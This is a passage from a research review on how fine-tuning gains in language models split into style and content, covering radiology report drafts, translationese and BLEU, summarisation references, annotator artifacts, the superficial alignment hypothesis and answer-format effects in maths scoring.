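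In the study by Huang and colleagues, radiologists chose when to use a draft rather than being assigned one at random, and they may have chosen simpler cases. Matching by chest or non-chest X-ray removes only part of this problem. A control group that didn't use the model showed no change in speed over the same period, so a general speed-up at the hospital is an unlikely explanation, but selective use is still possible. Leaving out any one radiologist didn't change the overall result.

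The design also can't show how much of the time saved came from correct findings and how much from familiar wording. Separating the two would require randomly assigning drafts with the same findings, written either in the radiologist's own style or in a neutral one. It's plausible that a local style saves time, but this study doesn't test whether it does.

Huang and colleagues suggest having two radiologists read each X-ray, one with the AI draft and one without. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a clinical study that did this with junior radiologists. Reports written with AI drafts averaged 4.36 for quality, and those written without averaged 4.12. Both groups included the same patients, so simpler cases can't explain the higher score. But an overall quality score can rise because of better findings or better prose,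 so it has the same weakness as the preference ratings.

### A reading study that isolates content

None of these groups had radiologists compare the same model's reports from before and after fine-tuning. A study that did so could separate style from content by also having one rewriter put the old model's reports, the fine-tuned model's reports and the originals into a common style. Readers would judge the reports both before and after rewriting, but no reader should see the same case in both forms.

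Suppose that, ignoring ties, readers prefer the fine-tuned model's report to the old model's in 70% of pairs before rewriting and 58% after. The lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 8, so 12 of the 20 points depended on style.

The rewriter would have to keep every finding, including the wrong ones. The radiologist review that Jeong and colleagues used for rewritten references would be a good check on this, and its realism ratings would show whether the rewriter had made the reports awkward to read. The study should include some deliberately faulty reports to test whether the rewriter corrects their errors.

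Readers should come from several institutions, including the one that supplied the training reports. If that institution's radiologists favour the fine-tuned model's original reports more strongly than outsiders do, but the two groups agree once the reports are rewritten in a common style, the difference is probably due to familiarity with the style. After each pair, readers should also guess which report came from the fine-tuned model. If they do better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the preferences of those who guessed correctly should be analysed separately.

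Radiologists should count errors before choosing the report they prefer, and keep the two judgments separate. They would mark false statements, list missing findings separately and decide which errors could change treatment. They would need the reason for the exam and any earlier scans to judge a pertinent negative or a word like "unchanged".

A hospital that also cares about fit could time its radiologists as they edit the unrewritten drafts, then weigh the minutes saved against the errors without combining them in one score.

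## Translation, summarisation and labelling: learning the references or the annotators

Translation researchers studied this problem years before anyone tested it by rewriting radiology references. Between 2019 and 2023, work on translation, news summaries and question answering found models that scored well partly because they had learned the writing style of the people who produced the data. Translation is a useful case because a bilingual reader can check the content against the source text.

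### Translationese and BLEU

Translationese is the typical wording of translated text. Translators tend to keep the source's word order, pick words that resemble the source's, and simplify. A German translation of an English news story can be correct and still read differently from a story written in German. If the reference is in translationese, a system that translates phrase by phrase will share many word sequences with it, which raises the system's BLEU score. A freer translation may be just as accurate but share fewer word sequences with the reference.

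Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, built an automatic post-editing (APE) model that makes translations read more like text originally written in German. They used existing models to translate 216.5 million German news sentences into English and back, and trained the APE model to recover each original sentence from its round-trip version. They then ran the APE model on the output of an English-to-German translation system.

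The test sets came from WMT, an annual translation competition. Half of the sentences were originally English news, so their German references are human translations. The other half were originally German news, so their references are natural German and the English sources are translations. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over four years of tests.

| German reference | BLEU before post-editing | BLEU after |
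|---|---|---|
| Natural German | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Human translation from English | 33.1 | 29.8 |

The same post-editing raised the BLEU score by 5.6 points against natural German references and lowered it by 3.3 against translated ones. The largest fall was on the 2016 test, from 38.2 to 32.2. Yet crowd workers rated the edited translations of those sentences slightly higher for fluency (4.59 out of 5, up from 4.49) and judged slightly more of them accurate (95.0%, up from 94.4%). With a stronger translation system, BLEU fell by almost as much and the ratings barely changed.

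Post-editing can correct errors as well as change style. In one sentence, the translation system had rendered a "club" used to beat someone as the kind that people join, and post-editing corrected it.

### Paraphrasing the references

If translationese in the references causes the problem, rewriting the references should reduce it. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020), linguists paraphrased the German references "as much as possible" without changing the meaning. The standard translation of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" keeps the source order, while one paraphrase starts with the churches' problems, which silence the bells. An earlier trial with milder instructions produced only small edits and hardly affected the scores.

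The table compares three systems. The first learned only from pairs of translated sentences, the second added post-editing, and the third added back-translation. In back-translation, a model translates natural German into English to create more training pairs with natural German as the target.

| Score | Translated pairs only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, out of 100 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
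| BLEU, standard references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first when computed with standard references, but gave the same order as the human raters when computed with paraphrased ones. The paraphrased references also raised Kendall's τ between BLEU and the human ranking from 0.72 to 0.79 across all 22 entries in the 2019 competition, and from 0.75 to 0.91 on the 2018 entries.

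The matching phrases help explain why. In the winning 2019 entry, the four-token sequence that most often matched the standard references was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. The most frequent matches with the paraphrases included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which carry much more of a story's content.

Raters scored the paraphrases as slightly less accurate than the standard references (81.8 against 85.3), so the reference that people rate highest isn't always the best one for scoring. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arose because a translation is harder to check when its structure differs from the source's.

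Pooling two standard translations with two paraphrases worked less well than using paraphrases alone. BLEU's τ was only 0.75, because BLEU credits a phrase that matches any reference, so the translationese in the standard translations still counted. Radiology developers who score against several references, as Jeong and colleagues recommend, should therefore publish a separate score for each reference instead of pooling the matches.

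### A fine-tuning gain under three kinds of reference

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) came close to addressing the question about fine-tuning in a follow-up, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*. They rebuilt the winning 2019 system one step at a time and measured each step with different references. The fine-tuning step trained the model further on 330,000 sentences from news commentary and earlier WMT tests. The ensemble step combined the predictions of four models. The table shows the change in BLEU from each step on the 2019 test.

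| Step | Translated references | Natural German references | Paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | −2.9 | +7.5 | +0.5 |
| Fine-tuning | +1.7 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Ensemble | +2.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning appears to improve scores with translated references and lower them with natural ones, but those two columns cover different sentences. The translated and paraphrased columns cover the same sentences. Scores against paraphrases are much lower overall, so the gains are easier to compare as percentages. Fine-tuning raised BLEU by 4.3% with translated references and 3.8% with paraphrased ones. Most of that gain seems not to depend on translationese, but the ensemble's gain disappeared with paraphrased references. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favours average, common wording.

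They then finished two versions of the system, using standard BLEU to choose the components and settings of one and paraphrased BLEU to choose those of the other.

| Measure | Chosen by standard BLEU | Chosen by paraphrased BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Overall quality, out of 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

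A developer using standard BLEU would have rejected the better system because it scored 5.2 points lower. Linguists who saw the source rated the quality, but their ratings covered meaning and grammar together, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in content.

### Translation with large language models

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models produce plenty of translationese despite learning from huge amounts of natural text, and traced the problem to SFT. Three expert translators marked unnatural, overly literal passages in samples from a widely used set of training translations. Such passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 40.4% of the English-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-English ones.

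When GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share with this much translationese fell from 43% to 25%, so the model could evidently write more naturally than it did when told to translate. Asking for natural wording in the original translation prompt didn't reliably help. Polishing the reference translations before SFT also made two smaller models' output more natural, which is better evidence that the models had learned translationese from the references.

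A manual analysis in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, found that automatic metrics generally agreed with human judgements but tended to score literal translations too highly.

The references may also no longer be better than the systems' translations. WMT's annotators mark errors in the human reference as if it were another entry. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained an error. Kim and colleagues also replaced names in the references with wrong ones. Two of the strongest learned metrics, MetricX-24 and XCOMET, scored the same translation higher when the reference had the wrong name than when it had the right one in 23% and 27% of cases respectively.

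### News summaries that readers prefer and ROUGE doesn't

Large collections of news summaries come from text that publishers wrote for other purposes. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points that accompany articles. XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary and removes it from the model's input.

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three models that differed in their exposure to such data. BRIO was a leading summariser, fine-tuned separately on each collection. T0 had trained on many tasks, including these summaries. GPT-3 was only instructed to summarise the article in a given number of sentences, and as far as they knew it hadn't trained on these collections. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three readers picked the best and worst summaries.

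| Model | Readers' best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Readers' best, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |

GPT-3 was the readers' favourite but came last on ROUGE-L in both cases. The ROUGE scores are for older articles from the standard test sets, because those have references, but the difference in articles is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap on XSum.

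T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-L by 3.8 points on CNN, 5.9 on the Daily Mail and 15.2 on XSum, all of which were in its training data. On a fourth collection, Newsroom, which wasn't, T0 scored 0.8 points lower than GPT-3. T0's lead seems to come from having seen each collection's references, though one exception is limited evidence.

When readers chose BRIO as the worst on BBC articles, they often mentioned misleading or incorrect information, so they were reacting to more than style. GPT-3's summaries also tended to be longer, and readers may favour length for its own sake. Agreement was limited, with all three readers agreeing on GPT-3 as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles.

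In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had annotators check whether summaries were faithful to the article. The annotators judged only 37% of XSum's reference summaries faithful, compared with 97% of the summaries by an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model. This is probably because XSum removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference, and that sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article. A model trained on such pairs learns to add details it has no source for, much as a radiology model learns to write "unchanged" without an earlier X-ray.

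Five XSum references in the prompt were enough to lower the GPT-3 model's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77 and raise its coherence rating from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5. The fine-tuned summarisers BRIO and Pegasus scored only 0.58 and 0.57 for faithfulness on XSum.

Zhang and colleagues then paid freelance writers for new summaries of 50 articles from each collection. With the original XSum references, models with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful, but the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness became clearly positive with the freelancers' references. ROUGE's poor record on XSum was therefore partly due to the original references.

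Even with better references, annotators disagreed about which style was best. Overall, they preferred the freelancers' summaries and the GPT-3 model's about equally often, but individual annotators consistently preferred one or the other. Their agreement on the better summary was close to chance (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.07). They agreed somewhat more on which summary contained more facts (α was 0.32). People's own writing habits may be a poor guide to what they like to read. One annotator, who had also written summaries for the study, rarely copied phrases from the article but preferred the GPT-3 model's summaries, which copied heavily from it, 57% of the time.

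### Splitting the data by annotator

In the translation and summarisation studies, the metric gave credit for similar wording. Annotators' habits can also raise a score that doesn't depend on wording, such as accuracy on multiple-choice questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on three datasets written by paid workers. OpenBookQA has questions about scientific facts, and CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that the first implied, contradicted or left open, and the model has to say which. A few people wrote most of the questions in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

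All the experiments fine-tuned BERT, a small language model. In the first, the model's input included a code identifying the worker who wrote each example. If the right answer didn't depend on who wrote the example, the code shouldn't have helped.

| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
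| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 |

Accuracy rose on all three, although the rise on CommonsenseQA wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12).

A model normally receives no such code, so the second experiment tested whether it could identify the worker from the text. BERT had to assign each example to one of the five most productive workers or to "other". On CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores for those five workers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.8 for the worker who had written 24% of the dataset. On MNLI, the scores were below 0.5.

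In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues tested the model on examples from workers who had written none of its training data. As a control, they used a random split of the same size, in which the same people could write both training and test examples. They held out five different groups of less productive workers in turn, and accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random split. Results on the other datasets were mixed, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 higher on CommonsenseQA and from 4.6 lower to 2.5 higher on MNLI.

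This split is like testing a radiology model at an external hospital, because the model can't benefit from having learned the habits of the people who wrote its training data. A report model gains from those habits by writing like the reference, whereas a question-answering model gains by using them as clues to the answer. For instance, if one worker tended to make the correct option the most detailed, a model could learn to choose the most detailed option without knowing the answer.

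Held-out workers may also write harder questions. Geva and colleagues therefore moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out worker's examples into the training data, in place of the same number of other examples. If the questions were inherently hard, training on some of them should make little difference to accuracy on the rest. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive workers, so difficulty wasn't the main problem. The model may have learned a worker's favourite topics as well as their phrasing, and this test can't separate the two.

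The added examples made little difference on MNLI. Geva and colleagues think this is because the dataset is large and the work was spread more evenly among its annotators. They recommend that different annotators write the training and test examples. Radiology developers could also use the second check, by replacing a small part of the training data with reports from the external hospital. A sharp rise in performance would suggest that local habits, including which diseases that hospital's radiologists tend to report, had caused much of the original drop.

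### Metrics for style, and embeddings that ignore it

More recently, *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well metrics measure style directly. Each metric was given a sample of someone's writing and two other texts of the same kind, such as emails or song lyrics, and was right if it scored the text by the same author as more similar. Guessing would be right half the time. BLEU was right in 70.0% of cases, StyleDistance, a model trained to represent style, in 66.5%, and the LLM judge GPT-4.1 in 80.7%. The texts had different content, so BLEU responds to an author's habits even when the message differs, though some of the matches may come from topics an author often returns to.

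A hospital that wants to score style separately from accuracy would need a metric that agrees with its readers. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, tested 32 metrics on texts that models had rewritten in someone else's style, in ten languages. They fitted each metric's output to human ratings and computed

Ψ = (E₀ − E_m) / (E₀ − E_H)

where E_m is the metric's average error in predicting the ratings, E₀ is the error from always predicting the average rating, and E_H is one annotator's error in predicting the consensus of the others. A metric with Ψ = 0 adds nothing, and one with Ψ = 1 does as well as a person.

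For style, the best single metrics reached 0.43, while all the metrics combined reached 0.78. Simple measures such as the amount of copied text did at least as well as the LLM judges once they had been fitted to the ratings. Before fitting, the judges' correlations with human style ratings ranged from 0.07 for GPT-5.5 to 0.39 for the fairly small Gemma 4 12B, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge of style. A hospital would need ratings from its own radiologists to calibrate any of these metrics.

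The opposite approach is to make a metric ignore style. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) started with a small embedding model, which represents each text as a single vector. For each original text, a language model wrote a much longer version with the same facts and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". The embedding model rated the false near-copy as closer to the original than the longer version in 99.58% of cases. Adeola then trained it to rate the longer version as closer.

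| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the true rewrite to the false near-copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| Average similarity of the same content in different styles | 0.7905 | 0.9559 |
| Precision in finding texts with the same content | 98.84% | 88.36% |

In the last two rows, which come from a separate collection of texts in several styles, training brought different styles of the same text closer together but also made many unrelated texts look alike, so the model retrieved the wrong ones more often. After training, it still preferred the false near-copy about 70% of the time. Nobody checked by hand whether the generated rewrites had kept the facts.

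The trained model also treated missing information as a difference in content. Its similarity scores for news articles and their summaries barely correlated with experts' ratings of factual consistency (0.02, down from 0.21), because even an accurate summary leaves out most of the article. If the model behaved the same way on radiology reports, it would penalise a terse report for omitting routine normal findings.

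## Fine-tuning experiments that vary style and knowledge separately

Researchers can also separate style from content during training. They fine-tune one copy of a model on data that mostly teaches a way of writing and another on data that teaches a task, then measure style and knowledge separately. They have done this mainly with general language models, because these models' knowledge is easier to check. A factual question or a maths problem usually has one right answer, however the model words it.

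### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some announced that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's open model LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

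The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so it shows roughly the best score an imitation model could get.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA | After 150M tokens of imitation | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
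| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Gudibande and colleagues used Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, to test LLaMA models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT, and found that the models' knowledge hadn't improved. They also fine-tuned separate copies of LLaMA on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the benchmark.

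| Model | No imitation | ChatGPT conversations | Benchmark-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's conversations lowered both models' scores, but fine-tuning on a much smaller set of targeted questions raised LLaMA 13B's score from 20 to 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Using a larger base model also helped more than adding conversations.

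However, the benchmark score also depends on style, because an answer counts as right only if it exactly matches an accepted one. The conversations taught the models to write long answers, which could lower the score even when the fact was correct. The targeted data taught them to answer in a few words, as the benchmark requires. Some of the difference between the two columns may therefore come from style. The study shows convincingly that crowd ratings can be high without any improvement on factual tests, but the table doesn't show how much the models forgot or learned.

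### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same year, Zhou and others released LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. It seemed to show that a good assistant needs little training. People judged its responses equal to GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, according to an expert's answer printed in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on AI systems that summarise research.

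Zhou and others proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. Alignment here means the post-training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

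The evidence for the hypothesis came mostly from human preferences, which the imitation experiments had shown to be a poor test of knowledge. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the LIMA results included no benchmark tests.

### Comparing word choices before and after alignment

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by comparing an aligned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, with its base model. They had the aligned model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely next token. At every position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's choice.

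The base model would have chosen the same token as the aligned model at 77.7% of positions. At another 14.5%, the aligned model's token was the base model's second or third choice. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which organise an answer, make it polite or refuse a request. The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried facts, such as "Chihuahua" in one answer. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

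This is good evidence that the base model already knew many of the facts. But counting tokens can make an important change look small. If a base model would write "small pleural effusion" and the fine-tuned one writes "no pleural effusion", two of the three words are the same but the finding is the opposite.

The base model also predicted each token with the aligned model's preceding words as context. After "Thank you for asking! The", it could continue to the right answer, which it might not have reached from its own opening. In a long calculation, a few changed tokens near the start could determine whether the rest is right.

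### Giving the untuned model style examples

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the effect of alignment without training. They wrote a prompt, URIAL, with general instructions for a helpful and harmless assistant and three example questions. The example answers were written like a typical chatbot's, with a friendly restatement of the question, a detailed list and a short summary. OpenAI's models rated the answers to 1,000 test instructions from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows the average score and the scores for two of the qualities.

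| Llama-2-7b | Average | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.90 | 3.14 | 1.57 |
| Examples with plainly written answers | 3.18 | 3.56 | 1.97 |
| URIAL | 4.33 | 4.16 | 4.29 |
| Aligned version (SFT and RL) | 4.47 | 4.26 | 5.00 |

Developers can turn this into a control for any fine-tuning gain:

1. Collect a few example outputs in the target style, for cases outside the test set.
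2. Score the untuned model with a plain prompt (S₀) and again with the examples in its prompt (Sₚ).
3. Score the fine-tuned model on the same test (S₁).
4. Divide Sₚ − S₀ by S₁ − S₀. The result is the part of the gain that the prompt alone can produce.

With URIAL, the Llama-2-7b base model achieved 91% of the aligned version's gain in score, or (4.33 − 2.90) / (4.47 − 2.90). For two stronger base models, the share is over 100% because they scored higher with URIAL than their aligned versions did (4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70b). These models may have lost some knowledge during fine-tuning. With URIAL, the Mistral base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its name to Meta, while the fine-tuned version denied that the name had changed.

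The prompt changed more than style, so the 91% can't be read as the share of the gain that came from style. The large rise in safety is a change in content, because refusing to help with a crime is a different action from helping. The rise in factuality is harder to interpret. The prompt may have helped the model use knowledge it already had, which would be a real improvement, or the judge may have given more credit to well-organised answers. Subtracting everything a prompt can achieve from the measured gain would therefore remove some real improvements in content.

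The control can also remove too little. Three examples can't contain all of a hospital's reporting conventions, and a model may not copy the ones they do contain. Bad examples can lower the untuned model's score, which makes the gain from fine-tuning look larger. In the summarisation experiments, XSum references in the prompt made GPT-3's summaries less faithful.

A developer could put five Boston reports into the prompt of the instruction-tuned MedGemma, which scored 21.9 on RadGraph-F1. If its score rose to 27, the prompt would leave only 3.3 of the 8.4 points unexplained. Scoring disease labels too would help show whether the examples had changed which conditions the model mentions, as they may have in the five-report experiment by Gulluk and colleagues.

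### Reasoning after style has levelled off

Testing the superficial alignment hypothesis on chatbot answers favours it, because layout and tone matter a lot in them. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with answers they could check. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as GSM8K (school maths problems) or SubQA (questions that require several steps). They also had GPT-4o choose the better of the two models' answers.

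| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o prefers LIMA model | GPT-4o prefers task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On the maths problems, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the less accurate model, which got about 85% of them wrong.

Another experiment varied the number of fine-tuning examples. Accuracy (P) followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. GPT-4o then classified the mistakes. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number rose to 1,000 and then to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for GSM8K.

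This result is a serious problem for the claim that a few examples are enough. If fine-tuning taught only format, accuracy should have levelled off when formatting errors did. However, the paper's argument from error types is weaker than it looks, because it compares only four versions of Llama-3 8B. Across those versions, total errors on GSM8K followed reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) more closely than formatting errors (r² = 0.93). The gap in accuracy between the two sets of 1,000 examples may also partly reflect format, because the task examples taught the model how to mark its final answer.

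Raghavendra and colleagues also wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's pretraining. Training on multi-step questions that covered none of these events raised accuracy on simple questions about them from 8% to 32%. The model may have become better at inferring or guessing answers, or at giving them in the expected form. A model can therefore score higher on a knowledge test without having learned the facts being tested.

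*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of alignment that it classed as superficial and added only that part to base models. This made the models safe and less toxic, but they still did worse than fully aligned models on school maths and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. These results fit the hypothesis better for manners and refusals than for reasoning.

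### What SFT does to stored knowledge

Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's knowledge while teaching it to answer in the right form. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models on factual questions and tested them on other facts. They grouped the training questions by how often the base model completed the fact correctly.

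Accuracy rose as the number of training examples went from 60 to 240, and then usually fell. Models trained on 1,920 examples scored up to 14% lower than models trained on 240. The training questions didn't contain the facts in the test, so the early rise probably came largely from learning how to answer. The later fall was steepest when the base model had never got the training facts right.

Ye and colleagues then restored the pre-fine-tuning values of the parameters that had changed most. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy after training on facts it had never completed correctly.

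| Parameters reset | 240 examples | 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| 20% | 59.1 | 54.8 |
| 40% | 59.8 | 55.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Resetting 20% of the parameters undid more than 90% of the total change from training, and the model got better at recalling facts. Most of the change was therefore unnecessary for this task, and some of it was harmful. This shows that a gain can combine better style with worse knowledge. For example, if style added 10 points and lost knowledge removed 4, the gain would be 6, which is less than style contributed. The experiment didn't measure style separately, so it doesn't show that the remaining change was style.

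A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the final ones are closest to the words it outputs. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, SFT changed the final layers most and left the middle ones fairly stable.

Where SFT changes a model doesn't prove what those changes do, so it can't establish that SFT mainly changes wording. Zhao and colleagues trained only the middle layers, which normally change least, on a maths task. Accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 28% for a standard method that trains all the layers. The middle layers were the most useful ones to train, at least for this task.

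### Post-training without pretraining

The early experiments used up to about 100,000 examples, and post-training now uses far more. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* that developers now use post-training to fit models to the kinds of tasks used to test them, much as they did before large language models. Companies collect or generate training data that resemble a new benchmark, and scores on the benchmark rise quickly.

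To test how much such training depends on earlier knowledge, they ran SFT on models with random parameters, which had no prior training. They used 3.2 million maths questions with worked answers and trained for about 100 billion tokens. The dataset's makers had removed questions that closely resembled the tests. They compared these models with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with and without the same SFT. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first attempt.

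| Model size and test | Base, strict format | Base, relaxed format | SFT from random parameters | SFT after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 74.4 | 90.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 74.8 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 4.2 | 61.8 | 79.5 | 93.6 |
| 14B, MATH-500 | 13.6 | 56.5 | 79.2 | 92.5 |
| 7B, harder competitions | 0.2 | 4.8 | 27.1 | 47.9 |

Learning how to present existing knowledge can't explain the 79.5%, because a model with random parameters has none. This is the clearest evidence that large-scale SFT can teach a capability. Pretraining still helped in every case, and maths needs less knowledge of the world than many other tasks. The skill was also narrow, as models trained only on maths did poorly on programming, whether or not they had been pretrained.

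These results show that whether fine-tuning teaches knowledge or mainly style depends heavily on the amount and kind of training data. They don't refute what LIMA showed about 1,000 examples. A radiology model could learn a good deal about images from hundreds of thousands of X-rays paired with reports, but mainly the format of the reports from a few hundred.

### Eliciting a capability or creating one

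Much of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes this program much shorter for many tasks. A short prompt, a small training set and a change to a few parameters can all count as evidence for it. This makes the hypothesis more precise, but a short program can improve the correctness of a model's answers as well as their style.

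In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) say that post-training elicits a capability if it makes a model more reliable at something it could already do within a reasonable number of attempts, and creates one if the model could not practically have done it before. They argue that both SFT and RL can do either, depending on where the training examples or candidate answers come from.

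With relaxed format rules, the 7B base model in the table solved 61.8% of the MATH-500 problems on the first attempt and 84.2% within five attempts, so much of its later score of 93.6% could be elicitation. On the harder competitions, it solved only 13.3% within five attempts before SFT, but 47.9% on the first attempt afterward. Answers that the base model could already produce within five attempts can't account for most of that gain, although some of the others might have appeared with many more attempts.

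Fine-tuning that only elicits existing capabilities can still improve accuracy. Suppose a model that writes radiology reports detects a particular pneumothorax in one of five attempts before fine-tuning and in every attempt afterwards. It has gained no new capability by Li and Liu's definition, but its reports have become more accurate. So even if the superficial alignment hypothesis were entirely true, the gains from fine-tuning would not necessarily be gains in style.

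### Answer format in mathematics

In maths, a large part of a gain can come from putting the final answer in a form the scoring software recognises. Hassid and colleagues scored the base models with both a strict format rule and more relaxed rules for finding the answer. On MATH-500, the 7B model's gain from SFT is 89.4 points when measured against the strict base score and 31.8 when measured against the relaxed one. So 57.6 points, or 64% of the apparent gain, came from how the software looked for answers. That share is 54% for the 14B model, but 14% for the 3B model and 7% for the 1.5B model, which solved few problems under either rule.

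For the 7B model on the harder competitions, the share was about 10%. Format therefore matters most when a model can already solve the problems but doesn't give the answers in the required form.

These experiments used SFT, but the starting score matters just as much for RL. If developers trained the same 7B base model with RL and measured the gain from 4.2 under the strict rule, that gain would include the same 57.6 points. RL can also teach format directly, because the software usually rewards a correct answer only if it recognises it.

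Li and Liu give a formula that shows how this works. In many RL methods, a penalty with strength β keeps the trained model close to the original. If p₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving the answer y and R(y) is the reward, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

q(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 for anything else, and β is about 0.28. The exponential then multiplies the weight of rewarded answers by 36. The invented example below shows the effect on one problem.

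| Model's answer | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, required format | 4% | 60% |
| Correct, another format | 58% | 24% |
| Wrong | 38% | 16% |

The strict score rises by 56 points, from 4% to 60%, but the chance of a correct answer in any format rises by only 22 points, from 62% to 84%. The other 34 points come from changes in format. The 22 points are an improvement in correctness, even though the model hasn't learned any answer it couldn't give before.

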